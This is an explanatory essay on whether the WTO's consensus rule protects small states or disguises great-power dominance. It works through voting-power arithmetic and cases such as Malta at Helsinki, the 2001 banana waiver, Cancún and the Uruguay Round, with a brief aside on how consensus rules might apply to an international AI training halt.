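# Whether consensus rules protect small states or disguise great-power dominance

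## What consensus means and how it differs from voting

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes without a vote if no government present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the treaties behind most world trade, works this way. It has 166 members, nearly all of them states. If any member can block a proposal by objecting, does the smallest have as much power as the largest?

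On paper, consensus protects small states because every member has the same formal veto, meaning a right under the rules to stop a decision by objecting. People who have spent much of their careers around the WTO disagree about whether Samoa can risk using that right against the United States. The same question arises in arms control, climate talks and, more recently, proposals for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems, where somebody would have to decide when training may start again.

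### The rule and its footnote

In Article IX:1 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the 1994 treaty that created the WTO, members agreed to keep deciding by consensus. A footnote defines a decision as made by consensus if "no Member, present at the meeting when the decision is taken ...".

The practice of consensus is older than its definition. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (Ehlermann and Ehring, 2005) points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty from which the WTO grew, provided only for voting and did not contain the word "consensus". Governments moved away from voting as their number rose. *WTO Decision-Making for the Future* (Low, 2011), written while Low worked in the WTO's secretariat, describes consensus becoming the working rule for practically everything. The drafters of 1994 then made the practice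 a treaty obligation.

Under the footnote, a member that supports a decision need not say so, but a member that wants to block it must be in the room and formally object. A delegate who complains at length without formally objecting has let the decision through. Silence and absence therefore count as assent. Low notes that many abstentions under GATT happened by default, because a government had missed the meeting or generally took no part.

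This matters most to governments with few diplomats. In October 2026, several smaller delegations complained of too many meetings on WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). They raised the complaint in the General Council, where all members meet between ministerial conferences. A delegation that cannot cover every meeting legally consents to whatever passes in the ones it misses.

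Some decisions do not need a meeting. Under a silence procedure, members receive a text and a deadline, and anyone who has not objected by then is taken to have agreed. The WTO's budget committee used one in November 2024 to endorse changes to the staff pension plan. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, sees similar methods spreading beyond such routine business. Its trade specialist Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, warns that a silence procedure counts a delegation as consenting when it lacked the resources to follow the file.

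### Unanimity, majorities and weighted votes

Under the WTO's definition, a decision passes by consensus if no member opposes it, whereas unanimity requires a yes from every member. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) cites a UN General Assembly resolution on a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency that drew 146 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions (Cuba, Iraq, Jordan, Sudan and Yemen). The resolution passed by majority and would also have passed by consensus, but the five abstentions would have blocked it under a unanimity rule.

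The WTO's treaty applies something very close to a unanimity rule to amendments of Article IX, which contains the consensus rule. Under Article X:2, such an amendment takes effect only once every member has accepted it by depositing a document with the director-general. A government can therefore block the amendment by doing nothing, whereas missing a General Council meeting would not stop an ordinary decision from passing. Two thirds of the members can send the amendment out for acceptance, as Naidu explains, but any one member that wants to keep the consensus rule can prevent it from taking effect.

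Low treats consensus and unanimity as roughly equivalent for theoretical purposes. This is reasonable when every member is present and paying attention, but much less so for a mission of two or three people, which may struggle to follow every meeting.

Majority voting keeps the members formally equal but takes away the veto. Under the WTO's rules each member has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast decides unless the treaty requires more. Admitting a new member takes two thirds of the members, and waiving an obligation or interpreting a provision takes three quarters. The WTO has 166 members but only 165 votes, because the European Union and its 27 states are all members but may cast only 27 votes between them. If everyone voted on an ordinary matter, 83 votes would carry it. The other 82 would lose, whether they all came from small states or included those of the United States and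 China.

Weighted voting also gives up equality. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, a member's votes depend largely on its financial stake. Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of the WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, contrasts the WTO with both on this ground in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. Votes could also be weighted by population. At the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the great powers' veto in the Security Council, complaining that equal votes would give one Icelander as much voting power as 1,120 Americans. Lockwood Payton observes that an argument from population would have given India a stronger claim to a veto than Britain or France.

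Many organisations keep a voting rule but try for consensus first. The chair at the IMF normally judges the sense of the meeting instead of calling a vote, and the General Assembly adopts roughly three quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Lockwood Payton argues that governments in such bodies still bargain with the vote in mind, since everyone can work out who would win it. An objector there may get nothing except a recorded defeat. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, delegates could vote on the text only after deciding, by a two-thirds majority, that all efforts at consensus had failed.

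So the value of an objection depends a good deal on what happens if consensus fails. The WTO also provides for a vote in that case, at least in its written rules.

### The vote that nobody calls

Under Article IX:1, if members cannot reach consensus, the matter "shall be decided by voting" unless the treaty provides otherwise.

WTO members almost never vote. Wolfe and Ungphakorn (2025), in *On the Rocks*, count one vote in the WTO's history, and that vote was a mistake. In July 1995 the General Council voted to admit Ecuador even though there was a consensus for admitting it. Van den Bossche writes of "very few" votes, but Ecuador's is the only one he names. Members have admitted every later newcomer by consensus, although the treaty requires only a two-thirds majority.

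WTO members have refused to vote even when the deadlock was embarrassing and the stakes for national policy were low. In 1999, they could not agree on a new director-general. Some suggested voting, but the idea failed because others feared it would set a precedent for votes on bigger issues. In November 2020, a group of academics and activists argued that consensus was letting rich countries veto what the majority needed. The group urged members to waive intellectual property rules during the COVID-19 pandemic by a three-quarters vote, but members did not hold one.

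Wolfe and Ungphakorn, a trade policy scholar and a former WTO official, give a practical reason for using consensus instead of voting. WTO agreements limit what governments may do about tariffs, farm subsidies and patents, and governments often need their own parliaments to approve the result. They argue that if a vote required the United States to scrap its Farm Bill, or Japan to open its rice market completely, the losers would not comply and the system of rules would break down. Members who feared such a vote could also prevent it by blocking the meeting's agenda. The 1994 statute that brought the WTO agreements into force in the United States makes preserving the consensus practice an objective of US policy.

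Low adds that large countries were willing to accept one vote each on the assumption that nobody would use the votes. If he is right, large members tolerated small members' equal votes mainly because those votes went unused.

Members now dispute whether the voting rule still has legal force. Australia has argued that voting remains the lawful fallback and that only practice prevents its use. On this reading, one member can block a decision only as long as the others choose not to vote. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group reply that three quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule, so returning to voting would depart from it. Naidu sets out both readings and concludes that members could settle the matter without amending the treaty.

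WTO members clearly cannot vote to make a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that join it, part of the WTO's rules. They have to add it to Annex 4 of the treaty, and under Article X:9 they may do this "exclusively by consensus". (The article's next sentence, on removing an agreement from the annex, omits "exclusively".) Members can amend Article X:9 itself only if all of them accept the change. A government can therefore block an agreement that would impose no obligations on it, and objectors are currently blocking one on electronic commerce with 67 participants.

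### What happens when no decision passes

An objector's gain from a veto depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if members adopt no decision. In two examples from the WTO, the default has opposite effects.

The first concerns trade disputes at the World Trade Organization. When a panel finds that a country has broken the rules, the members adopt its ruling unless there is a consensus to reject it. The winning country is also a member, so it can keep its win by objecting to the rejection. For now, the losing country can still escape the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges left.

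The other is a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members first made it in 1998 and had to keep renewing it for it to stay in force, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). When they met in Yaoundé in March 2026 to renew it again, 164 members backed an extension to the end of 2030 and two, Brazil and Türkiye, blocked it, according to the US government in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The promise expired. It had still not been renewed after the General Council met in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

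The same footnote applied in both cases. A country can preserve a ruling by objecting to scrapping it, but when two countries objected to extending a promise, it ended for everybody. By writing an expiry date into an agreement, its drafters decide in advance that a lone objector can help those who want it to end.

The drafters of a training halt would face the same choice. A training halt is an international agreement that bans AI training runs above a set amount of computation. In training, developers feed a system enormous quantities of data and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. The computation this takes is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Limits for the largest systems are numbers with more than twenty zeros. No such halt is in force, though researchers have drafted agreements for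 one. If the limit stayed in place until governments agreed by consensus to raise or remove it, one objecting government could prolong the halt. If the limit expired unless they agreed by consensus to renew it, one government that wanted to resume training could end the halt by objecting.

There are two rival views of whether the equal right to object gives states equal influence. The ACP and African Groups told the WTO in 2024 that consensus gives every member an equal say, whatever its size or level of development. On this view, it especially protects the smallest and poorest members, because no majority can impose on them an obligation they have refused. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg makes the fullest case for the opposing view, that consensus at the WTO is organized hypocrisy, in which governments honour the equal right in public while the powerful ones decide the outcomes. Low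 describes something similar as "a hidden system of weighted voting", in which a small country suffers far more for defying a large one than a large one does for defying a small one.

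## The argument that an equal right to object protects small states

In May 2024 Samoa, on behalf of the ACP and African Groups, gave the WTO's General Council a paper defending consensus. India had recently stopped 126 members from adding an investment agreement to the WTO's rules, and nine other members had responded by proposing "responsible consensus". Samoa and its allies opposed adding any qualifier to "consensus".

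In the passages that Van den Bossche quotes, the two groups praise the WTO for giving every member, whatever its size, "the wherewithal to secure certain outcomes in its interests". They add that consensus protects "especially the smallest, poorest and most vulnerable Members" from "the vagaries of power dynamics". The ACP Group had circulated a version alone two weeks earlier. *Clash of perspectives on “consensus-based” decision-making at WTO* (Kanth, 2024) quotes its description of consensus as "a fundamental guarantee which is non-negotiable for the ACP". Hardly anyone at the WTO openly disputes the principle. Every reform submission that Naidu reviewed in July 2026 affirmed consensus, including those whose sponsors went on to suggest ways around it.

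The argument rests on sovereign equality, the principle that states are equal in law however unequal they are in power. A state takes on an obligation only by consenting to it, and at the WTO a state that does not consent can block the decision. Samoa has the same right to object as the United States. If each government objects to any proposal that would leave it worse off than the default outcome, then any proposal that passes must leave every member at least as well off as it would have been with no decision, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Majority voting does not guarantee this, because the majority could pass a measure that leaves the minority worse off. On this view, small states gain most from the right to object, because a large state can also protect itself through the size of its market or by walking away, whereas Samoa has little else to rely on.

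A weakness of this argument is that a small mission can consent merely by staying silent or missing the meeting. Members can require explicit agreement when they care enough about an issue. At Doha in 2001, the ministers who launched a round of WTO trade talks promised that negotiations on four disputed topics would begin only by "explicit consensus", which most naturally means that silence would not count as agreement. Small missions can also share the work of reading and objecting by speaking through a group, as dozens of them did through Samoa.

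### One part in 166

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index that makes the claim of equal power precise. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that its assent would complete the decision if the members of a body assented one at a time in random order.

If a decision needs everybody, the last member in line always completes it. The 166 members of the WTO can line up in 166! ways (166 × 165 × 164 and so on down to 1), and any given member comes last in 165! of them. Its index is therefore

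165! / 166! = 1/166, or about 0.6%.

Samoa and the United States get the same figure.

At the IMF, by contrast, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has 16.5%, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. This makes it the only member that can block these decisions alone. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the United States as letting its share of the votes fall while still protecting its veto.

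Treating the other members as a crowd of very small voters makes the American index easy to estimate. The United States completes the decision whenever it joins the line after the others have supplied at least 68.5 of their 83.5 percentage points. That is the last 15/83.5 of the line, so its index is about 18%, about thirty times that of a WTO member. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites earlier work by Leech, who found that the American index falls steeply as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 100%, the index would be 1/191, because all 191 IMF members would have to agree.

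A rule that requires everyone's agreement cancels out differences in voting weight, but so does giving each member one vote. Under a simple majority of 166 equal votes, each member is equally likely to cast the deciding vote, so the index is again 1/166. By this measure, Samoa has no reason to prefer consensus to majority voting.

Consensus and majority voting differ in how much power they give a member to stop a decision and to bring one about. Suppose all 166 governments decided by tossing coins. Under consensus, one member's no always defeats the proposal, while its yes makes the difference only if the other 165 coins also come up yes, a chance of 1 in 2^165, or about 1 in 5 × 10^49. Under majority voting, a member's choice changes the result about 6% of the time, whether it is a yes or a no. Governments do not toss coins, but the calculation illustrates how much more a veto helps a member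 block a decision than bring one about. The two groups claimed more for consensus than the power to block, saying that it lets small members "secure" outcomes.

The index also measures the power of alliances badly. The EU and its 27 states are 28 of the WTO's members, and if they acted separately their indices would add up to 17%. Because they negotiate as one, they count as a single player among 139, with an index of 0.7%. The index therefore implies that the EU loses most of its power by negotiating jointly, which is plainly wrong for trade talks.

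The calculation also leaves out who wrote the proposal and what a government might suffer for objecting to it. Samoa's formal veto is worth little unless it is also an effective veto, meaning that Samoa can bear the consequences of using it and others will respect it. Defenders of consensus can answer that small states have used their vetoes against much larger states and won. The next three cases test that claim.

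### Malta and the Helsinki Final Act

In July 1975 Malta, with about 300,000 people, held up an agreement that the United States, the Soviet Union and 32 other governments wanted to sign. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe had spent two years negotiating the agreement, which covered borders, trade and human rights and was later known as the Helsinki Final Act. Malta could delay it because the conference made decisions by consensus.

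ADST's *Negotiating the Helsinki Final Act Soviet Style* (2021) records the recollections of George Jaeger, an American diplomat who negotiated with the Maltese. Malta's prime minister, Dom Mintoff, wanted the Final Act to establish special links with the Arab world and to require Soviet and American forces to withdraw gradually from the Mediterranean. The other delegations assumed the demand was just for the record and largely ignored it. By the end of June, Malta was threatening to withhold its consent to the whole agreement.

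On 10 July, 34 delegations backed a Canadian proposal to meet in Helsinki on 30 July, and Malta refused. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, was in Geneva that day to see the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. "How to move Malta I don't know," Kissinger told him, according to the White House's *Gromyko Memcons* (1975). They discussed going ahead without Malta. Kissinger thought the Dutch and many neutral countries would refuse, and that some governments would see it as a precedent for how small countries are treated.

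The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records that the two men returned to the subject over dinner. Soviet diplomats had by then suggested a "consensus-minus-one", which the Italians had rejected. The Soviets also suggested that the 34 step outside the meeting hall and give the Finnish hosts their agreement one by one, which would technically leave the consensus rule intact. Albert Sherer, the head of the American delegation, doubted that this would work, because some small countries would side with Malta against what looked like pressure from the big powers. Gromyko was impatient with such scruples and said that "Principle should serve policy, not policy serve principle."

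A Soviet ambassador insulted the Maltese negotiators while Jaeger, by arrangement, acted as their friend. The Maltese walked out at one in the morning without conceding anything. Kissinger had guessed at dinner that they would give in the next day. Instead, Malta offered to accept the package if the others added a phrase making "reduction of armed forces in the region" one purpose of future contacts in the Mediterranean.

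The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes how opposition to the Maltese amendment ended. The French, who had firmly opposed it, began to worry about their relations with Arab governments, which were praising Mintoff. The West Germans then dropped a plan to telephone him because they didn't want to use up their own goodwill on the matter. On 12 July the NATO delegations agreed to accept the Maltese wording unchanged, and on 1 August the leaders signed the Final Act with the amendment included.

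Malta's objection held partly because time was short. Kissinger had said that missing the end of July would mean waiting until the end of August. Governments that found Mintoff infuriating also wanted to keep the rule he was using. Malta had no patron for them to pressure, either, and Kissinger remarked of Mintoff, "I think his strength is that he's doing it on his own."

It is harder to judge what Malta gained. It got its phrase and a promise of further contacts with Mediterranean states outside the conference, but no fleet had to leave. The British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, read the amendment and told Kissinger that "it means nothing". Jaeger recalled that governments accepted it on the private understanding that they would never carry it out. He was speaking 25 years later, but Callaghan's remark, made that same week, supports his account. Maltese accounts are more favourable,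 and the University of Malta's *Report on the international academic conference on Helsinki plus 40* (2016) treats the Mediterranean chapter as the result of a campaign going back to 1973. Yet NZPA-Reuter's *Maltese threat delays end of East-West talks* reported that in 1978 Malta threatened to block the next round of talks unless the conference set up a special committee on the Mediterranean. That suggests the 1975 wording had achieved little for Malta.

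### The price of a banana waiver

Latin American banana exporters did better against the EU in 2001, because they asked for terms with a penalty attached.

The EU charged ACP countries lower tariffs than it charged other exporters. This violated the first article of GATT, which requires each member to give all the others its best tariff. The EU therefore needed a waiver, which is permission from the WTO's members to depart from a rule. Its previous waiver ran out in February 2000, and it asked for another in March. Bassilekin (2007), who advised the ACP Group's delegation in Geneva, describes what followed in *Possibility of obtaining a new ACP-EC waiver at the WTO*. For over a year, the Latin American countries kept members from even considering the request, mainly on procedural grounds. They feared that the EU's planned new banana tariff would shut them out.

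When ministers met in Doha in November 2001, the ACP Group announced that it would not accept the declaration launching the new trade round unless it got the waiver. If the Latin Americans blocked the waiver, the ACP states could block the round.

So the EU made concessions. The annex to the waiver, in the WTO's *European Communities* (2001), let the exporters ask an arbitrator whether the EU's future tariff would preserve their total access to its market. If the arbitrator found that it would not, the EU had to correct the tariff and the arbitrator would review it again. If the EU failed a second time, the waiver would stop covering bananas. Most of the exporters withdrew their objection on these terms, but Ecuador held out for a further assurance about its own access and got one. Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia had also threatened to block the waiver, over canned tuna. The EU's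 trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, promised them a quota at a 12% tariff instead of 24%. On 14 November members adopted the waiver by consensus.

The exporters used the annex four years later. The EU proposed a tariff of €230 a tonne, and they replied that €75 would be realistic. The arbitrators ruled against the EU in August 2005 and again in October, and the waiver lapsed for bananas when a tariff of €176 came in the following January. That was more than twice the exporters' figure, and Ecuador opened a new legal complaint within the year. The EU did not agree until December 2009 to lower the tariff in steps, reaching €114 by 2017. The objection at Doha gave the exporters a strong legal position, but they needed eight more years of litigation and bargaining to secure a lower tariff.

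The exporters' objection held because members would not call a vote, and because without a waiver the EU had no lawful way to keep its promise to the ACP states. The EU and its partners did not formally need the exporters' agreement, since three quarters of the members can grant a waiver by vote, and a dozen banana exporters and three tuna producers were far too few to block one.

The default outcome was bad for the ACP states too. Although the group called consensus a protection for the poorest in 2024, in 2000 and 2001 others' objections could block the waiver it needed. It eventually got the waiver, but the tuna concession reduced its members' advantage in the European market, and the banana preference later lost its legal cover. This does not refute the claim that consensus leaves nobody worse off than the default, since a reduced waiver was better than none. But that guarantee offers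 little protection to a state that cannot tolerate the default. The best reply is that the ACP states also had a veto and used it by withholding consent to the new round.

### Four topics at Cancún

At the WTO's ministerial conference in Cancún in September 2003, the EU, Japan, Korea and Switzerland wanted to start negotiating agreements on foreign investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures. These were the topics for which ministers had promised "explicit consensus". Negotiators called them the Singapore issues, after the city where ministers first took them up in 1996. Many developing countries, including the ACP states, objected because the agreements could limit their freedom to regulate foreign investors or support local firms.

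On 13 September the chair, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, circulated a draft that would have opened talks on three of the topics and sped up work on the fourth. The South Centre's *Chronology of Events in the Cancun WTO Ministerial Conference* (2003) reported that most members had already spoken against all four. The *Washington Tariff & Trade Letter* (2003) reported that the poorest countries were angry that the draft seemed to break the promise made at Doha.

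Derbez then held Green Room meetings, invitation-only WTO talks in which a few members settle texts before all members see them. He called in nine ministers at one in the morning on the last day, and about thirty after breakfast. He suggested opening talks on government purchasing and customs and dropping the other two topics for good. The EU reportedly agreed. India was also willing, in exchange for a deal on agriculture, according to Madhyam's *Cancun Conundrum*.

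Derbez allowed a break so that ministers could consult their groups. Over 60 members from the African Union, the ACP Group and the least developed countries met and decided not to give way on any of the four topics. Botswana's minister reported this to the Green Room. The EU then offered to give up three topics and keep only customs, if it got results on other matters. Korea and Japan would not drop any. Derbez concluded that there was no consensus and closed the conference, which surprised many ministers. Brazil's minister had asked to set the four topics aside and move on to agriculture.

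Unlike Malta, Botswana did not act alone at Cancún, although Kanth later wrote that "it was Botswana that blocked" the Singapore issues. Botswana spoke for more than a third of the membership, while Korea and Japan were rejecting the same compromise from the other side. The Irish Times' *Talks collapse takes delegates by surprise despite signs of failure* reports that Kenya's delegate delivered the refusal, so even the spokesman's identity is uncertain. Not all the objectors saw the refusal as final. Trinidad and Tobago's trade minister said of the Caribbean countries, "We were simply saying not now."

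On 1 August 2004, the WTO's General Council adopted the *Doha Work Programme* (2004), which ruled out work towards negotiations on investment, competition or government purchasing during the Doha Round. In the same paragraph of the decision, members agreed "by explicit consensus" to start negotiating on customs. The Third World Network, which follows trade talks from a developing-country standpoint, pointed out that the text was vague about what would happen to the three topics after the round.

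This is close to what the EU had offered on the last afternoon in Cancún. The objectors still gained something by refusing, even though the conference failed. The EU had arrived demanding all four topics and came down to one only after they refused. Its offer had also been conditional and unacceptable to Korea and Japan, but by 2004 the whole membership had adopted the single topic. The refusal lasted because so many governments shared it that none could easily be isolated, and because they could point to an earlier promise. It also helped that they were content with the default outcome, in which no talks began.

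### Blocking and shaping

Cancún also supplies the best evidence against the argument. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali went there to ask rich countries to phase out cotton subsidies and to compensate African growers in the meantime. They had the same veto over cotton as over investment rules, but a veto can only prevent a decision. It could spare African governments new obligations on investment, but it could not stop the United States from subsidising its cotton farmers. The four countries left Cancún with nothing, and the decision of August 2004 gave them a subcommittee and a promise to treat cotton "ambitiously, expeditiously, and specifically" within the farm talks, with no date for ending the subsidies.

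A veto lets a state block decisions rather than shape them, so it helps a state that wants to keep things as they are much more than one that wants to change them. Defenders of consensus make the good point that a state can refuse something others want until it gets something it wants. Malta and Ecuador both did this, and so did the ACP Group to get its waiver.

There is a limit, however, to what an objector can win. Suppose a decision is worth 100 to the other governments, and their outside option (what they could get by leaving the talks or acting without the objector) is worth 30. They will concede at most 70. If their outside option improves to 90, they will concede at most 10. In 2001 the EU had no good alternative to a waiver. On the day the Cancún talks collapsed, the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, named the US alternative, which was to pursue bilateral and regional trade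 agreements. A cotton exporter that held up the Doha Round would also have held up the farm reforms it wanted, so its threat to do so was hard to believe. Ministers from African and other poor countries regretted that the fight over the Singapore issues had taken attention away from agriculture and cotton.

Whether small states gain most from consensus depends on the alternative. The 60 objectors at Cancún would probably have lost if votes had been weighted like the IMF's. With one vote each, they might not have needed a veto, because most members were already on their side, but Malta would have lost by 34 to 1, and the banana exporters by a wide margin. Consensus helps a small state most when it stands alone. When poor countries stand together, they are often the majority, and consensus lets a rich country block their proposals. The cotton growers might well have won a vote in 2003, though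 the United States seems very unlikely to have changed its farm policy because of one.

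## The argument that WTO consensus is organized hypocrisy

When Malta and Ecuador held out, the governments they opposed had no good way to proceed without them. In the early 1990s the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, found a way to proceed without any country that refused. Developing countries then accepted a package of trade agreements, though many of them had opposed parts of it for years, and nobody broke the consensus rule.

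Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) builds on that episode to argue that WTO consensus is organized hypocrisy. Steinberg had earlier worked as a lawyer for the US trade representative. A preliminary paper, Steinberg's *Consensus Decision-Making at the GATT and WTO* (1995), dates from the month the WTO opened and has the phrase "neorealist model of institutions" in its subtitle. Neorealists hold that the distribution of power among states explains most of what states do, including inside international organisations.

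### The origin of the phrase

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that an organisation that cannot meet all the demands on it can satisfy some people with what it says and others with what it does. A city council might please environmentalists by adopting a plan to cut traffic, and drivers by never funding it. Brunsson saw this less as a moral failing than as a way for organisations to survive.

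The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied the idea to states in his 1999 book *Sovereignty*, using "organized hypocrisy" for longstanding norms that states frequently violate. For centuries, rulers have professed not to interfere in one another's internal affairs but have interfered when it suited them. In a review of the book, Kingsbury (2000) traced several of its ideas to Brunsson and to the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen.

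Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, credits March and Olsen with distinguishing two ways of deciding how to act. A government that follows a "logic of appropriateness" does what others expect of a government in its position. One that follows a "logic of consequences" does whatever will get the result it wants. Krasner's chapter *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011) describes the two logics as decoupled, so that states keep professing sovereignty while often acting against it.

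Steinberg uses "organized hypocrisy" a little differently from Krasner, whose rulers break the norm they profess. WTO members strictly follow the consensus rule, but Steinberg sees a gap between the equality that supposedly justifies it and the unequal results that governments reach under it. The fact that no member has ever lost its right to object therefore doesn't rebut his argument.

### Two kinds of bargaining

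Steinberg divides trade bargaining into two kinds. In law-based bargaining, governments rely on their equal procedural rights. Since any member can block a decision, Steinberg expects results that leave all members better off and share the gains roughly evenly. In power-based bargaining, governments use pressure from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets, threats and exit. This pressure gives large members' wishes more weight without giving them more votes, which Steinberg calls invisible weighting. He expects the results to favour the powerful and allows that some members may end up worse off than before.

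Market size matters because governments offer lower tariffs at home in exchange for lower tariffs abroad, and exporters value a small opening in the American market more than a large one in Samoa's. In a later article, *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, Steinberg (2009) measured each member's market by its share of the combined GDP of all GATT members. The United States had about 65% in the early years and Britain another 10%. By 1973 the American share had fallen below 40% and the EC's had passed 20%, and from then on the two needed each other's support to pass anything.

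For most of this period, the large members asked little of the small ones, whose markets hardly interested them. Each member had to give all the others its lowest tariff, so small countries received any tariff cuts the large ones gave each other, even though many kept their own tariffs high. Small countries gained considerable market access as a result, but they had little to offer in exchange for more.

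Lamp (2013), in *Lawmaking in the Multilateral Trading System*, retells how Zoellick met the G-20, a new group of developing countries that wanted rich countries to cut their farm subsidies, at Cancún in 2003. Zoellick wrote down their demands and asked them to continue. When they didn't understand, he explained that in a trade negotiation they also had to say what they would offer in exchange. Nobody answered, and he left. Lamp thinks they could reasonably have replied that the existing rules already favoured rich countries' subsidies, so rich countries should cut them without getting anything in return. But they shared Zoellick's idea of a trade negotiation, or at least did not challenge it.

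Steinberg's main empirical finding is that governments have launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. Launching a round mostly means agreeing on a list of topics. Negotiators can fairly easily give every objector a topic, and a government that dislikes one can hope to defeat it later. Closing a round produces hard law, meaning precise and binding obligations that other members can enforce. If small states have a say over the list but large states settle the obligations, the treaty can favor large states even when the procedure has treated all members equally for years.

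Steinberg's division is probably too neat. *Uruguay Round Negotiations*, Beder's critical history of the talks that led to the WTO, quotes Michael Ryan's judgement that American trade sanctions helped start that round in 1986. While ten developing countries, including India and Brazil, resisted talks on services, patents and investment, the United States retaliated against Brazilian and South Korean trade. On that account, power shaped the launch as well. The 2001 launch at Doha fits Steinberg's view better, since the ACP states and the banana exporters both won concessions before it.

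### How the Uruguay Round ended

By 1990 the round had lasted four years, and many developing countries still opposed the new agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. They had little reason to give in, because a government that refused would keep what it had. In the previous round, which ended in 1979, each government had chosen which of several separate codes to sign, and a major amendment to GATT did not bind members that rejected it. India could refuse new rules on patents and still claim the best American and European tariffs.

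The American plan was to change that default. In a passage that Beder quotes, Steinberg says that officials at the US trade representative's office began in late spring 1990 to build support within the government for what some of them called "the power play". The State Department agreed. In October the Americans put the plan to the EC's negotiators, who backed it. (Steinberg's 2009 article dates the joint decision to 1991, the year in which the idea entered the negotiating drafts.)

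First, the drafters put all the agreements into one package, the "single undertaking". To join the new WTO, a country had to accept the whole package. It could no longer take the tariff agreement and leave the one on patents.

The package also contained GATT 1994, a new version of GATT that was the same in substance as the 1947 treaty but legally separate from it. Under the new text, WTO members would have to give one another their best tariffs.

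The United States and the EC would then join the WTO and withdraw from the old GATT. Their promise under the 1947 treaty to give every member their best tariffs would lapse, and the same promise under the new treaty would not cover a country that had refused the package, so that country would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world. Washington and Brussels had to say only that they would be free to raise tariffs on such a country, not that they would do so.

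A hypothetical example shows why this worked. Suppose a developing country values its existing access to the two markets at 100. The package offers new openings for its textiles worth 10, in return for obligations that would make it 30 worse off, so accepting would leave it with 80. Under the old default, it refuses and keeps 100. If refusing would instead leave it with 40, it accepts, and it would have accepted any package that left it with more than 40.

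The consensus rule is the same in both cases, and the country consents freely in the sense that it still has the right to object. The package leaves the country better off than the default outcome, as defenders of consensus promise, but that default is now much worse than what the country had before the negotiation.

Leaving was also lawful and quick. Kerr, a trade scholar writing about withdrawals from GATT, records that the Republic of China gave notice on 6 March 1950 and left sixty days later, on 5 May. Lebanon, Syria and Liberia were the only other countries to leave before the WTO absorbed the treaty. The right to leave had always existed, but a small country that used it hurt mainly itself.

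If all the developing countries had refused together, the Americans and Europeans would have lost many guarantees for their own exporters, and the plan might have failed. But each government had to consider what would happen if it refused and its competitors joined. A textile exporter left outside would have lost customers to suppliers inside. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber, whose *Ruling the World* Steinberg cites, calls this kind of influence "go-it-alone power". States that can move ahead by themselves remove the status quo as an option for everyone else, and others may then join an arrangement they wish did not exist.

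It is less clear that the power play closed the round. Ministers met in Brussels in December 1990, two months after the EC had backed the plan, but failed to finish the round because of a quarrel over European farm subsidies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *World Trade Talks Collapse in Brussels*, agriculture isolated the Europeans from the United States and much of the developing world. In a statement kept by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), the United States blamed the EC, Japan and Korea for the failure and praised the "very constructive attitude" of many developing countries, particularly in Latin America.

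The United States and the EC reached a farm deal only at the end of 1992. France, the EC's biggest farm exporter, threatened for months to veto it but gave way under heavy pressure from its 11 partners (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Governments concluded the Uruguay Round in December 1993 and signed the agreements at Marrakesh in April 1994.

Steinberg's account is consistent with the delay, because it implies that no deal is concluded until the two largest markets agree. But Europe held up the talks longest, and some of the developing countries that signed were already opening their economies and may have needed little pressure. The power play best explains why countries that disliked the rules on patents and services accepted them with the rest of the deal. It is less useful for explaining the timing or the consent of governments that wanted the deal anyway.

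Defenders of consensus can reply that this argument is a complaint about unequal markets. The United States and the EC could have left GATT under any voting rule, and a majority of poor countries could not have voted them back in. The reply is sound, but it implies that an equal right to object protects a small state only while the others need its agreement, since large states can leave and take their markets with them.

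### Why powerful states keep the rule

Steinberg argues that the United States and the EC could get their way but kept a rule that lets any government obstruct them, partly because the rule gives them information. The governments that draft a trade agreement need to know what the others will accept. When any government can block an agreement, each has a reason to state its objections, and the drafters can adjust the text until the others find it tolerable, or at least not worth fighting. Under weighted voting, the drafters could stop listening as soon as they had enough votes.

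The other part is legitimacy, because a parliament will more readily accept obligations its government agreed to than those imposed by an organisation in which the country has a fraction of a vote. Consensus lets a government tell its public that it consented as an equal, even if the terms were largely settled elsewhere.

Legitimacy seems to explain the use of consensus better than the drafters' need for information does. Governments exaggerate their objections when they hope to get something in return, so the drafters learn less from what a delegation says than from how long it holds out. They could also consult widely under any voting rule. The alternatives to consensus were unattractive to large states. Beder writes that the United States at first preferred to weight votes by the size of each economy, but recognised that this would deter many countries from joining. With one vote each,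 developing countries would have gained control as their number grew. Beder dates the turn to consensus to 1959 and attributes it to the wish to prevent this.

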